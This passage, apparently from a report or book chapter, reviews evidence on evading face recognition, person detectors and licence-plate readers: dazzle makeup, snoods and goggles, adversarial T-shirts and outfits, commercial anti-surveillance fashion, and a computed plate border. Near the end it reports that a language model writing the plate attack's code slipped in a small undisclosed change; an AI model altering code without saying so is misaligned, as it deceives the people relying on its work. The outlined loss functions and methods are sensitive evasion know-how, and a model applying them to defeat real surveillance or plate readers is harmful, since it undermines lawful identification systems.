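According to Harvey, security systems stopped using the Viola-Jones detector between about 2013 and 2016, and his site has advised against the first five looks since 2016. *Computer Vision Dazzle Camouflage* (2020), a copy of the site from June 2020, states that the pictured look does not apply to neural face detectors, and it advises readers not to recreate the designs.

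That same season, people protesting against the killing of George Floyd shared the makeup tips on social media. Digital Trends' *'Dazzle' makeup won't trick facial recognition. Here's what experts say will* describes a Pittsburgh makeup artist who tried the technique against her iPhone. The phone recognised her until the fifth attempt, when she added stick-on gems. This is weak evidence about police software, because unlocking a phone is a different task from searching a database. That year Harvey himself advised people to wear a mask, because it was easier.

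Members of the Dazzle Club, a group of artists who explored surveillance in public places, told Nylon that the makeup would protect protesters in photographs taken by other people, though a lone wearer would stand out. Dazed (2025) reported that activists were still teaching it in workshops and young people were trying it on TikTok. One activist recalled wearing it while occupying a coal mine. The police took mugshots afterwards and she never heard from them again, but she had no way of knowing whether they had run her picture through any software.

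Harvey disputes that CV Dazzle as a whole has failed. He describes it as a method in which the designer studies a particular algorithm and designs a look to defeat it. In 2020 he published two new looks aimed at neural networks, but his table of results covers only the first five looks.

### 120 ideas and a laptop camera

Harvey began with the detector and worked out what would make it fail. In *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) instead asked six product designers what they would wear if they did not want a camera to recognise them, and told them nothing about what the software could do. A two-hour workshop produced 120 ideas. The researchers merged similar ones and kept 50 for further work.

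In the spring of 2021, during a Covid lockdown, they tried mock-ups on themselves. They used two of the recognition models in DeepFace, an open-source package, with either a laptop camera or an external one. An idea passed only if it defeated every combination of model and camera, and 19 did.

Only one makeup design, made of geometric shapes, worked. The researchers suggest that makeup tends to emphasise features. Masks and false features worked only if they hid the eyes and nose bridge. A projector on a bicycle helmet that threw geometric shapes onto the face also worked, as did some glasses that shone invisible light at the camera.

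Some of these would have been very uncomfortable to wear, so the team simplified them before volunteers tried them on. The final seven were three patterned snoods (fabric tubes, made from tights, that pull up over the face), a pair of safety goggles, glasses with small lights, a hat that shone white light onto the face, and a cap that shone coloured light onto it. The idea for the goggles came when a researcher wearing a dusty pair found that their phone would not unlock. None of the seven was makeup, so the project's only evidence on makeup comes from the first round of tests.

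The changes had drawbacks, as the glasses now gave off ordinary visible light and the cap showed moving colours instead of the geometric shapes that had worked. Petrelli and colleagues later called it a mistake to prioritise the product over the technology.

### Fourteen people, three cameras

Fourteen volunteers, all white, then walked past three cameras with a bare face and in each disguise. One camera hung high in the corner of a hall, like ordinary CCTV. The second pointed down from above a door in a corridor, where a row of spotlights made the light change quickly. The third faced them at head height, as at a passport gate.

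At the gate, both recognition models identified every bare-faced volunteer correctly, and their accuracy stayed above 70% for seven of the ten disguise conditions, which counted lights on and lights off separately. Recognition was much worse in the hall and corridor. There the better model exceeded 70% only for bare faces, for people wearing the white-light hat with its light off, and, in the corridor, for one of the snoods. The other model does not appear to have reached 70% in either place, even on bare faces.

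The height of the camera in the hall therefore accounted for much of the effect that a wearer might have credited to the disguise. A snood patterned with lines failed to prevent recognition in the corridor but was the most effective disguise at the gate, which suggests how unstable results from 14 people can be.

### Thirty-nine people at the gate

The team used only the gate for the larger study because recognition was most likely to work there. They recruited 39 people and grouped them as 22 white, 9 brown and 8 black. The software used one good photograph of each person to try to identify whoever was in the video.

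In 2023 the team tested the videos with every combination of six recognition models, three face detectors and three ways of measuring the distance between embeddings, 54 in all. In 2024 they repeated the test with three newer models and four detectors. Finally, they tested one of the best new combinations on a database enlarged from 39 people to 3,000 with public photographs of strangers.

The table gives the share of videos in which the software named the right person. It covers videos of the white participants, the largest group, filmed with the lights on.

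| Disguise | 2023, best combination | 2024, best combination | 2024, one fixed combination | The fixed combination, 3,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| White-light hat | 55% | 45% | 32% | 24% |
| Coloured-light cap | 68% | 76% | 57% | 65% |
| Glasses with lights | 59% | 73% | 55% | 57% |
| Safety goggles | 40% | 68% | 50% | 24% |
| Snood with crosses | 48% | 95% | 95% | 68% |
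| Snood with blobs | 33% | 90% | 71% | 30% |
| Snood with lines | 18% | 76% | 62% | 20% |

The first two columns use whichever combination did best for each disguise. They therefore overstate how well the software would perform in use, because an operator has to choose one combination before knowing what people will wear.

The snoods were much less effective against newer software. In the best 2023 result for the snood with blobs, the software found only six faces across all the white participants' videos, compared with 391 when they were bare-faced. In 2024 it found more than 300. The disguise had worked mainly by preventing detection, and once the detector could find the face, the recognition model often had enough information to identify the wearer.

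In a statistical model covering all 39 people, the goggles cut the odds of a correct identification to about a quarter of those for a bare face, with both a leading 2023 combination and a leading 2024 one. The snood with lines was less effective with the newer combination, cutting the odds to about a twentieth with the 2023 one and about a quarter with the 2024 one.

Enlarging the database made goggles and snoods more effective because it added more strangers who might resemble a half-hidden face. Correct identification of participants wearing goggles fell from 67% to 11% for the brown participants and from 38% to 12% for the black participants, while bare-faced recognition in those groups stayed the same. The extra faces did not make the lit glasses or coloured cap more effective.

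Lights sometimes made no difference. In 2023 the software recognised white participants in the coloured cap slightly more often with the lights on than off. Petrelli and colleagues also conclude that the two lit hats made black participants easier to recognise, but their 2023 figures for the white-light hat don't support this. The best combination recognised seven of the eight black participants bare-faced and six with the light on. A difference of one person is too small to support a claim in either direction.

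The difficulty of identifying someone varied as much between faces as between disguises. Among the white participants, the hardest person to identify without a disguise was about eight times harder than the easiest, although that person had paused in front of the camera for several seconds. A buyer whose face is already hard to identify would therefore think almost any product worked.

The team's counting method also makes the disguises look more effective. They took two frames per second and labelled each video with the name the software gave most often. In an example from the paper, the software finds ten faces in a video of a man called Luigi and names him four times and another man five times. The video counts as a misidentification. A police system with Luigi on its watchlist acts on the best frame, so any of the four correct matches could have raised an alert if its score was above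 the threshold. The team did not report the threshold they used.

### Stripes computed for any face

Computed makeup patterns may work better than ordinary makeup. In *Dodging Attack Using Carefully Crafted Natural Makeup*, Guetta, Shabtai and colleagues (2021) tested computed makeup that looked normal. In a physical test with two cameras, the software recognised participants in 1.2% of frames with the computed makeup, 34% with random makeup and 48% with none. Most of the effect remains after controlling for random makeup, but the software already missed bare faces in about half the frames.

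In *Adversarial Camouflage* (2026), Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues wanted one pattern that would work on everybody and that people could paint by hand. Their program draws stripes or chevrons across the face and adjusts their colours, width and angle to make the painted face less similar to the original. The researchers were at the University of Luxembourg and had funding from the country's army.

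The first of three stages of testing used photographs of 1,680 people with the patterns blended in. Some patterns computed on one model also worked well against another. A chevron pattern computed on TransFace, one of the newer transformer networks, cut the share of faces recognised to 47% on that model and 2% on FaceNet, an older network. Other patterns hardly transferred. One cut recognition to 9% on FaceNet but left it at 85% on TransFace.

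Next, the researchers had an AI image generator paint the patterns onto 92 photographs so that they followed the shape of the face. The best chevron pattern reduced average recognition across ten models to 26%. Two random patterns left it at 88% and 86%.

The last test used real paint. The team took 1,120 photographs of 20 people of African, Asian and European descent, in five poses and at two distances, with good cameras and steady light. The models compared pairs of photographs to determine whether they showed the same person, using thresholds the team had set that day from unpainted pictures. Average accuracy was 99.5% without paint, 94.9% with a random pattern and 80.2% with the best computed pattern.

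With this design, recognition was 26% in simulation but 80% on skin. Five of the ten models stayed above 90%, including TransFace, the model the researchers had computed the pattern for. The two versions of FaceNet fell furthest, to 55% and 49%. A test on FaceNet alone would therefore suggest that the paint works about half the time, although the best of the newer networks failed only a few times in a hundred.

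Borsukiewicz and colleagues found that the paint reduced the similarity scores, but often not enough to bring them below the threshold for a match. Several participants said their phones would not unlock while they wore the paint, which the researchers attribute to a stricter threshold. For the same reason, they expect the paint to work better against searches of very large databases. This is plausible, but they did not run such a search.

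### Why covering the face may work better

The Luxembourg researchers write that in most situations covering the face would be simpler and give stronger anonymity. Paint leaves the shape of the eyes, nose and jaw visible, and its pattern has to cause a particular network to make an error. A covering removes information that every network uses, so its wearer needs to know much less about the operator's software, and a crooked edge or faded colour matters less.

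How well a disguise works depends heavily on how much of the face it covers, and where. *Can we still avoid automatic face detection?* reported that people found about 60% of faces when as little as a quarter of the face was visible, whereas Google's photo software Picasa needed 60% of the face visible for a similar result. Detectors have improved since then, as the snoods showed. Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, told Digital Trends in 2020 that a mask or bandana was enough to throw off most systems, but in the first laboratory tests by Petrelli and colleagues, masks failed if they left the eyes and nose bridge visible. Later software updates removed much of the protection that medical masks had given.

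Nobody has tested the goggles, the snoods and the computed paint on the same people with the same software. The 24% for goggles comes from identifying a person in a video from among 3,000 candidates, while the 80% for paint comes from comparing pairs of good photographs, which is much easier for the software. The argument for covering the face therefore depends more on how covering works than on a direct comparison.

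### Police and shop systems

Both studies used only open-source recognition models. Petrelli and colleagues had promised volunteers that their videos would stay on a local computer, which ruled out commercial services. They also hoped to use real CCTV, but couldn't connect the closed system they had obtained to their software, so they filmed with a good USB camera.

They argue that their gate was still a fair approximation of real use, because their best combinations recognised 88% to 100% of bare faces and NEC's commercial software had recognised 89% in a British police trial. But NEC's task was much harder. Its software picked people out of a street crowd and searched watchlists of up to 10,000, while the open-source models were shown one person at a time walking up to a camera and chose among 39. NEC's similar score therefore suggests that its software was better, and it might also have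 coped better with a snood.

Other differences could help the wearer. A shop's camera may look down from a ceiling, as in the hall where even bare faces were hard to recognise. The photographs in the database also matter. When the team added four more views of each person to its database, accuracy on bare faces dropped by about 20%, though the team had expected recognition to improve.

Some evidence suggests that a disguise that covers the face and carries a computed pattern can evade commercial products. *Face De-Identification* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed textured meshes that evaded two phone systems and two access-control systems in physical tests. Making a mesh requires a 3D printer, and it must fit the wearer's face closely. According to the survey, transfer to unknown commercial systems is still a central challenge when the maker cannot query them.

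## Patterned clothing and the software that detects people

Shirts and jumpers sold as protection from face recognition usually leave the face bare. Many of their patterns come from research on different software, called person detectors, which locates whole people in a picture and draws a box around each one but does not identify them. A security firm might use a person detector to count visitors, or to sound an alarm when somebody walks into a warehouse at night.

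A face recognition system compares only the face crop, so the woman in the earlier worked example would score about 0.62 whether or not her jumper was patterned. If a system searched for faces only inside the boxes drawn by a person detector, a jumper that fooled the detector might also hide her face, but she would have to know that the camera worked that way.

### A cardboard square in Leuven

The best-known pattern of this kind is a printed square, about 40 cm wide, that a person holds in front of the body. Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé of KU Leuven in Belgium computed it to defeat YOLOv2, a freely available detector in the YOLO ("You Only Look Once") family, which many researchers use (*Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, 2019).

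YOLOv2 divides a picture into a grid and proposes five boxes for each cell. Every box has an objectness score, which estimates whether it contains any object at all, and a set of class scores, which estimate what the object is. The researchers' program started with a square of random colours and pasted it onto people in photographs, varying its size, angle and brightness. It then adjusted the colours to minimise

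$$L = \alpha L_{nps} + \beta L_{tv} + L_{obj}$$

The first two terms penalise unprintable colours and sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, as in the work on eyeglass frames. The third is the highest objectness score in the picture.

The team also tried lowering the class score for "person", alone or together with the objectness score. One of the resulting patterns looked like a teddy bear, and the detector labelled it as one. Thys and colleagues warned that such a pattern transfers less well to detectors whose training data contain no teddy bears. The warning also applies to some clothes now on sale.

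Of the people YOLOv2 found in the digital test without any square, it still found 87% when the square contained random noise and 26% when the square contained the best computed pattern. The pattern that attacked only the class score left 78% detected, which is not much better than noise.

The researchers filmed people holding a printed square. They wrote that it seemed to work "quite well" if held in the right position, but gave no success rate. They reported that their patterns transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a very different design. They suggested that a T-shirt print might one day make its wearer virtually invisible to cameras using YOLO.

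### From cardboard to cloth

Cloth wrinkles when its wearer moves, so a pattern computed for a flat board may not work on clothing. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial T-shirt! Evading Person Detectors in A Physical World*, measured the wrinkles by printing a checkerboard on a T-shirt, filming people walking in it, and tracking how the corners of the squares moved between frames. Their program then bent each candidate pattern in the same ways while computing it, using 40 short videos.

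The team printed the result on a white T-shirt and filmed 24 more videos with a phone. Two or three people walked through each scene, one of them in the shirt. The table gives the share of frames in which the attack on YOLOv2 succeeded.

| Pattern on the T-shirt | Added digitally | Filmed |
|---|---|---|
| KU Leuven pattern | 24% | 18% |
| New pattern, computed without wrinkles | 48% | 37% |
| New pattern, computed with wrinkles | 74% | 57% |

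The filmed rate of 57% is the average of 64% indoors, 47% outdoors, and 59% in places and on people absent from the training videos. A version computed for the Faster R-CNN detector succeeded against it in 61% of frames digitally and 47% on film.

The shirt worked well only within about 20 degrees of face-on and up to about four metres from the camera. Beyond seven metres the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. When the wearer sat down, which hid part of the print, the success rate fell to 32%. A pattern computed for one of the two detectors succeeded against the other in only 10% to 13% of frames, even in the digital test. Xu and colleagues then computed a pattern against both detectors at once, and in digital testing it worked about half the time on each.

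They counted a detection only if its confidence was at least 0.7, which makes evasion easier than the Leuven team's threshold of 0.4.

Online shops were already selling "adversarial" T-shirts by then. In Quartz's *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don’t fool security cameras*, Xue Lin, one of the researchers behind the new shirt, doubted that the shop versions worked, since her team had optimised its own design heavily and still got less than 60%. The same article introduced the shirts as a claimed defence against "face-detecting algorithms", although the experiment it described had tested person detectors.

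### How much a grey rectangle does

Wu, Lim and colleagues at the University of Maryland and Facebook AI studied transfer in more detail in *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019). They computed patterns on 10,000 photographs, pasted each pattern onto images of people, and ran eight detectors on the results. They also tested a plain grey rectangle, because anything that covers a person's torso makes the person harder to detect.

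They measured average precision, which combines the share of people a detector finds with the share of its boxes that are right, across all confidence thresholds. A perfect detector scores 100. These are the scores for three of the detectors.

| Detector | Nothing added | Grey rectangle | Pattern computed for YOLOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 63.6 | 48.0 | 10.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 81.6 | 65.6 | 18.1 |
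| Faster R-CNN | 82.2 | 50.0 | 21.5 |

The pattern computed for YOLOv2 also worked well against other detectors in image files, but on Faster R-CNN the grey rectangle alone caused more than half of the drop in score. Transfer was weaker in the other direction, as a pattern computed for Faster R-CNN reduced YOLOv3's score only to 40.2.

The researchers next tested printed posters, photographing them at 15 locations. The YOLOv2 poster was much less effective when held upside down, which is good evidence that the detector was reacting to the specific pattern and that a colourful print alone would not work. The posters were less effective than the image files. To find out why, the researchers dressed small printed photographs of people in paper patterns and photographed those. These "paper dolls" did only slightly better than the posters, so Wu and colleagues attributed most of the loss to the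 camera's pixelation and compression.

Finally, Wu and colleagues had the patterns printed on shirts and photographed a person wearing them at ten locations, from the front and back and at two distances. Shirts with the YOLOv2 pattern hid the wearer from YOLOv2 about half the time but did not work well against the other detectors. The shirts were also not very effective against FCOS, a newer detector that the poster had fooled easily. They suspect this is because FCOS was trained on many images of people in shirts and few of people holding posters.

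Allowing for wrinkles when designing the pattern raised the success rate in the experiments by Xu and colleagues but lowered it in those by Wu and colleagues. One difference is that Xu's group copied wrinkles from real videos, while Wu's group simulated random crumpling.

Wu and colleagues also note that their attacks leave the face, hands and legs uncovered. They give this as one reason people are harder to hide than stop signs, which a pattern can cover entirely. Because the face is uncovered, the shirts offer little protection from face recognition.

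### Whole outfits and newer detectors

A camera can't see a square on the chest when the wearer's back is turned. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2022) dealt with this in *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World* by computing a pattern that repeats across the cloth, so that some of it faces the camera from any side. They made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed fabric.

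More recent designs cover the body from neck to ankle and have had much higher success rates. *AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) describes a shirt and trousers that look roughly like ordinary camouflage. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese Academy of Military Science. Their program assembles the camouflage from small tiles, changing the shapes on each tile and the tile's position while a simulated person turns in front of a simulated camera in sun, rain, dusk and darkness. They tested the camouflage on ten openly available detectors, including YOLOv13 from 2025 and YOLO26 from 2026.

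In the digital test on YOLOv5, the outfit hid the simulated person in 97.5% of images. Random camouflage did so in 12.8%, and the KU Leuven square in 12.6%. The square did poorly in large part because it was small; when the researchers repeated its pattern over the whole outfit, its success rate rose to 62.1%.

Distance still weakened the effect. The computed pattern's success rate fell from 95.9% at three metres to 60.8% at nine, while the rate for random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2%, presumably because small figures are harder to detect in any clothes. The computed pattern's advantage therefore shrank from 79 percentage points to 29. A camera on a lamp post may well be more than nine metres from the people it films.

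Camouflage computed for YOLOv8 also succeeded against YOLOv5 in 75.8% of images and against YOLO26 in 63.2%. Wang and colleagues chose these pairs as examples of strong transfer, so other pairs may have done worse. Still, transfer between detectors has improved a great deal since 2019, when the rates were 10% to 13%.

The team then had the outfit made and filmed people wearing it indoors and outdoors. The outfit evaded detection more than 90% of the time at most viewing angles, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. The paper's main text does not name the detector used in these tests.

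Other researchers have made clothes to fool detectors that use thermal cameras, which form a picture from heat. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026), volunteers stood in front of a camera connected to YOLOv9, wearing clothes with a computed pattern, clothes with a random pattern, or ordinary clothes. The attack success rates were as follows:

| Clothing | Indoors | Outdoors |
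|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern | 80% | 77% |
| Random pattern | 27% | 23% |
| Ordinary clothes | 7% | 8% |

This design is better than most because it separates the effect of the computation from the effect of wearing something odd. The computation accounts for about 54 percentage points in both settings. In *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), another group tested clothes against detectors that combine ordinary and thermal images, using five volunteers and the same kinds of control clothing, and reported that the clothes evaded several such detectors.

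These experiments can define success generously. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025), two actors turned in circles in printed shirts and trousers, and the researchers counted a success if no "person" box from the software overlapped the box marking the actor by more than half. Overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. A small box around the head and shoulders could therefore count as a success for the clothes, although an operator would see that the software had found somebody. Wu and colleagues had put such cases in a separate category, "partial success".

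Most of the rates also count single frames, including those in *VFACamou* (2026), which describes printed textures filmed outdoors. As with the forehead patch, even a high rate leaves some frames in which the software detects the wearer, and one may be enough to set off an alarm. But a system that tracks people across frames might lose the wearer, because it needs a fairly steady series of boxes.

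The sceptics of 2019 were right about the shirts sold then, but clothing with computed patterns has since become effective against current, openly published person detectors at short range. A buyer can learn very little about face recognition from these results, because the researchers counted how often the detectors drew boxes around bodies.

### What Cap_able tested

Cap_able, an Italian label founded by Rachele Didero and Federica Busani, knits its patterns into the fabric instead of printing them. According to Digital Trends' *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, its crop tops start at €560 and a hoodie costs €620.

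The company has made two claims. In Dezeen's *Cap_able blocks facial recognition software with knitted clothing*, it makes the narrower one, that YOLO does not recognise the wearers as people and "instead identifies dogs, zebras, or giraffes within the fabric". This claim concerns an object detector, and the research above makes it plausible for some version of YOLO at some distance.

In MediaCat's *Q&A*, Didero makes the broader claim that a garment with a woven adversarial image can protect the wearer's facial biometric data, which will either be undetectable or end up in the wrong category, such as "animal". She cites the test with YOLO as support. Politecnico di Milano's *The inventor of the sweaters that block facial recognition* repeats the claim and the test in nearly the same words.

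The YOLO result does not support the claim about faces. YOLO's standard version sorts objects into 80 everyday classes, including people and zebras, but a face-recognition system has no "animal" category. The animals may even be a weakness in the design, given the Leuven team's warning about patterns that resemble a different class.

Some publications made no distinction between object detection and face recognition. Maker Faire Rome's *An Italian fabric to deceive facial recognition systems* calls YOLO the most advanced "facial recognition algorithm". New Atlas embedded the company's video "Test facial recognition with YOLO", and a reader commented that this was object detection and had nothing to do with face recognition.

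Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* reports that Cap_able's own six-person team tests the collection with YOLO. The company has published demonstration videos, but in the statements quoted above, it gives no success rate and doesn't specify which version of YOLO it used. The versions in this section alone span about a decade.

NtechLab, an outside company that sells face recognition, ran its software on Cap_able's own video and told Biometric Update's *designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion* that it had detected all the faces. NtechLab has an interest in that result, and the test covered detection, not identification. But one would expect the software to detect uncovered faces, and anyone with a free face detector could check the result on the same video. NtechLab also offered to help Cap_able with further tests.

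### Printed faces and printed number plates

Urban Privacy, a label from Leipzig, at least aims at the right software. Nicole Scheller founded it in 2017 as part of her graduation project, according to Yaacov (2026), in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?*, and the product designer Daniel Preuß joined her later. Its Faception shirts, from €35, carry dozens of printed faces. Preuß's claim is that the patterns "confuse algorithms and make it way harder to pin you down". (Its Urban Ghost coat, which has infrared lights in the hood, belongs with the infrared products in a later section.)

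Adam Harvey had tried something similar in 2016 with HyperFace, a fabric he made with Hyphen-Labs. According to the Irish Times' *The fashion line designed to trick surveillance cameras*, the fabric is meant to give a system thousands of false hits so that it can't distinguish the real faces.

For this to protect the wearer, the false faces have to interfere with the recognition of the real one. ShinyShiny's *Rise of 'AI camouflage'* (2026) quotes Didero, who also talks about simulated faces, as saying that recognition systems "freak out when they see multiple faces at once". The British police systems described earlier routinely process many faces at once because they film crowds. Ten printed faces would give such a system ten more embeddings, which would probably match nobody on the watchlist, and the wearer's own face would get the same score as before. The trick could work on a system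 that keeps only one face per person or runs out of computing time. Urban Privacy doesn't appear to have published a test showing that the trick works, or named the software it has in mind.

Kate Rose's Adversarial Fashion line targets number-plate readers rather than software that detects people. The garments carry text laid out like number plates, so that a plate reader will record them as passing vehicles. Rose, a hacker and fashion designer, showed the collection at the DefCon security conference in Las Vegas in August 2019. The Guardian's *The fashion line designed to trick surveillance cameras* (2019) reports that the idea came from a conversation with Dave Maass, a researcher at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group.

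Rose's shirts are meant to put false entries into the operator's database, not to hide the wearer. If they work, the records become less reliable for everyone, but the wearer's own car remains as visible as before. A good test would check a working plate reader's log for the text on the shirt and count how many passes produced an entry. No such figures appear to have been published. Plate readers have different triggers, and one that must detect a vehicle first might never scan a pedestrian's shirt. The later discussion of the car wrap covers patterns by another maker, noRecognition.

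### Protest, and Bell's assessment

In July 2026, The Guardian asked Jennifer Bell, a senior lecturer at the Nottingham School of Art & Design, about this kind of clothing. She said that "none of these products are tried and tested" and that many surveillance systems can cope with a little resistance. Bell is a fashion researcher, and this was her assessment rather than an experimental result. Cap_able has tested its knitwear on YOLO, so her statement is best read as saying that the products lack independent tests under real conditions, which is how Digital Trends understood it. Schneier quotes her in *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* and worries that the clothes are mostly "security theater".

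Publicity for new designs is still more confident than this. The month after Bell's remarks, *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance* (Ravenscroft, 2026) described a colourful shirt that "cannot be detected using AI video systems". No researcher cited in this section claims as much, and even Wang and colleagues' full-body outfit failed to hide its wearer in about four out of ten images at nine metres.

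The designers reply that hiding is only part of the purpose. Didero told Domus (*A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems*, 2026) that her garments are meant to communicate, make a problem visible and provoke a reaction. In The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend*, she also points out that people can refuse cookies on a website but can't opt out of cameras in the street. Scheller thinks the clothes can both protect identity and raise awareness because they are so eye-catching. Preuß accepts that no design can guarantee security and thinks fashion is valuable for spreading the debate. Harvey regards technical camouflage as inherently a stopgap, according to Bluewin's *Are AI cameras overwhelmed by outfits like these?*

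Bell agrees with much of this. She called the clothes "a visible sign of resistance" even if they don't work perfectly. A €35 shirt covered in faces works as a protest whether or not it confuses any camera, and being conspicuous may make it more effective.

But the reply doesn't justify the claim about biometric data. Somebody who buys a jumper to start conversations loses nothing if face recognition still works on her, but if she wears it to a demonstration because she believes the police can't identify her, she may take a risk she would otherwise have avoided, with her face in view of the camera.

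## A printed frame around a licence plate

Marking the letters and numbers of a licence plate is illegal in many places. In *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (April 2026), Kalidasu and Ganapathy of the University of Texas at Austin present SPAR, a printed border that leaves the plate itself unmarked. SPAR is a poster that sits between the plate and the car, so that its pattern shows on all four sides of the plate.

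The attack tested whether someone with little money and limited technical knowledge could fool a modern plate reader. It cost less than $100 in total, about half of it for printing.

### How a border can spoil a reading

A pattern outside the plate would normally fall outside the detector's box, where it couldn't affect the model that reads the characters. Kalidasu and Ganapathy therefore computed a border that makes the detector draw its box too large. They also wanted to lower the detector's confidence, so that the system might miss the plate altogether. One term, which the computer tried to make as small as possible, covers both aims:

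$$L_{det} = -\frac{\text{overlap}(B, A)}{c}$$

Here *B* is the detector's box, *A* is a rectangle around the whole border, and *c* is the detector's confidence. Overlap means the same as in the tests of printed clothes. The term falls when the box grows to match the border or when the confidence drops.

A second term compares the reading model's output with a string the attacker chose. The researchers made one border for impersonation, using another plate's number as the string, and one for disruption, using a random string. A third term is the total variation penalty used for the 2016 eyeglass frames.

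The finished borders contain large shapes that resemble "w", "3", "M" and East Asian characters. Kalidasu and Ganapathy think the reading model responds to these shapes as it would to real text. They write that earlier attacks on plate readers had targeted either detection or reading, but not both.

As with faces, the two aims can conflict, because an impersonation fails if the detector misses the plate. In the physical tests, the disruption border lowered the detector's confidence by an average of 17.8%, compared with 3.2% for the impersonation border.

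### One car, one plate and one reader

The researchers attacked fast-alpr, a free, open-source plate reader, with full white-box access to its models. They defend this by saying that security engineers normally assume an attacker knows how a system works. They computed the borders for one car and its plate, using 240 photographs they took by day, in the evening and at night. They don't claim that the borders would work on another car, plate or reader.

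The plate number chosen for impersonation differed from the real one by only two characters. Impersonating a particular stranger's car would usually require changing more than that, and the study doesn't show how often this would succeed.

For the physical tests, the researchers photographed the plate with the disruption border, with the impersonation border and with no border. A drone took pictures in full sunlight from up to 10 metres away and 3.5 metres above the ground. They also used a phone, held at about head height, up to 50 feet behind the car and 20 feet to either side. They repeated the phone test in full sun, at dusk, at night under dim street lamps, and at night with the phone's flash. For the digital test, they pasted the borders into the 358 phone pictures taken without a border.

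| Test | Correct reads with the disruption border | Readings as the chosen number with the impersonation border |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | Down 72.5% | 15.9% |
| Physical, all conditions | Down 49.2% | 13.8% |
| Physical, best light | Down 60.0% (full sun) | 17.8% (dusk) |
| Physical, night with flash | Up 35% | No rate in the text; the attack "greatly struggled" |

The middle column shows changes relative to the plate without a border. If fast-alpr read a plate without a border correctly in 80 photographs out of 100, a drop of 49.2% would leave about 41 correct readings. Kalidasu and Ganapathy chose this measure because the software missed the plate in many photographs even when the plate had no border.

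The detector they had used to compute the borders often failed to find the distant plate in the phone pictures, so they switched to a larger version of it for that test. The disruption border lowered the smaller detector's confidence by 20.5% and the larger one's by 14.2%. The physical results therefore include some transfer, though only to a closely related model, and the border might have done better against the original.

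Changes in viewing angle, which had weakened the patterned glasses and T-shirts, had little effect on the borders. Kalidasu and Ganapathy found that the results depended on the camera's angle little more than they did when the camera positions were shuffled at random. The paper's text and tables differ on which border was slightly more sensitive to angle, but the difference between the borders is small. Distance mattered much more than angle, as it did for the bare plate.

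The paper's abstract reports a 60% reduction in accuracy and an 18% impersonation rate "under optimal conditions", but omits the averages of 49.2% and 13.8% and the night result. The 60% and 18% figures come from different borders in different light, so one driver could not have achieved both at once.

### The border that helped the camera

At night with the flash, the disruption border made fast-alpr work better. Correct reads rose by 35%, failed detections fell by 44.3%, and misreadings fell by 22.0%.

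The researchers had expected the border to fail in this test because licence plates are retroreflective: they send light back towards its source. In a flash picture, the plate is bright and the paper around it is dark. The researchers suspect that fast-alpr's main difficulty with the bare plate was finding it, since the characters were easy to read once the software had located the plate. They had computed the disruption border to make the detector draw a box around the whole border, so detecting the border also located the plate inside it.

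Kalidasu and Ganapathy call this a partial success because the border attracted the detector's box as they intended, but for a driver trying to avoid being recorded it would be a failure. They think a border that reflected light as the plate does would succeed fully, but they didn't make one.

The flash test may also be the closest to how many plate readers work after dark, since they light the plate with their own infrared lamps. But a phone's flash gives visible light, and a printed pattern can look quite different in infrared, so the result doesn't directly apply to those readers. The researchers list infrared cameras among the problems for later work.

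### What an ordinary frame would have done

The physical tests compare the computed borders with no border at all. They don't include a plain frame or one with a random pattern, so they can't show how much of the effect comes from the computation. In the research on clothing, a grey rectangle alone caused more than half of the drop in one detector's score.

The study does contain a rough substitute. In the digital test, Kalidasu and Ganapathy recomputed the disruption border without the total variation penalty, and the number of correct reads was 98.7% higher than with the full design. It was 107% higher when they instead left out a step that matches the border to the plate's perspective in each training photograph. The full design had left 27.5% of the original correct reads, so the two weakened borders left about 55% and 57%, which is still a cut of more than 40%.

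These borders still contained computed patterns, so they aren't a proper control. But the result makes it plausible that a fair part of the 72.5% comes from having any busy pattern around the plate. Testing a dealer's frame with a random print would have settled the question easily.

The percentages also apply to single photographs, whereas a Flock camera takes roughly six to twelve stills of each passing car. If a plate reader is right on 80% of photographs of a bare plate, and the border cuts this by 60%, it is still right on 32%. If the photographs were independent, the chance of it misreading all six would be about 10%, or about 4% with the average cut of 49.2%. The real chances of failure would be higher, because photographs taken a moment apart look much alike and the software may select the wrong one of several conflicting readings. Still, the camera could record the correct plate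 on most journeys even if the border spoils most photographs.

Even if every attempt to read the plate fails, police may still be able to find the car by its appearance, and an odd poster around the plate could make that easier.

### Coding assistants and commercial cameras

Kalidasu and Ganapathy described what they wanted in general terms to two language models, ChatGPT 5.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet, which wrote all of the attack's code. The models also suggested the perspective step and the total variation penalty, which the researchers present as their main contributions. Both techniques are well known, though nobody had combined them in an attack on a plate reader. The code from one of the models also included a small, undisclosed change to the calculation.

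The two university researchers call it "deeply concerning" that language models can do so much of this work. Their demonstration is striking, but it is a single project, and they could judge whether a suggestion made sense and knew how to measure the outcome. The study didn't test novices or make a comparison with people working without an assistant, so it doesn't show how much the models would help an ordinary driver.

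The researchers did not test the borders on any commercial plate reader because, they say, they didn't want to enable real-world harm. For the same reason, they have not released their software, which somebody could adapt with a language model's help. They have also kept their photographs private because the images show a real plate. Other researchers would have to rebuild the attack from the paper's description to check it.

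This restraint is reasonable, but it leaves open whether a border computed for fast-alpr would work on a police camera.

### Earlier attacks on plate readers

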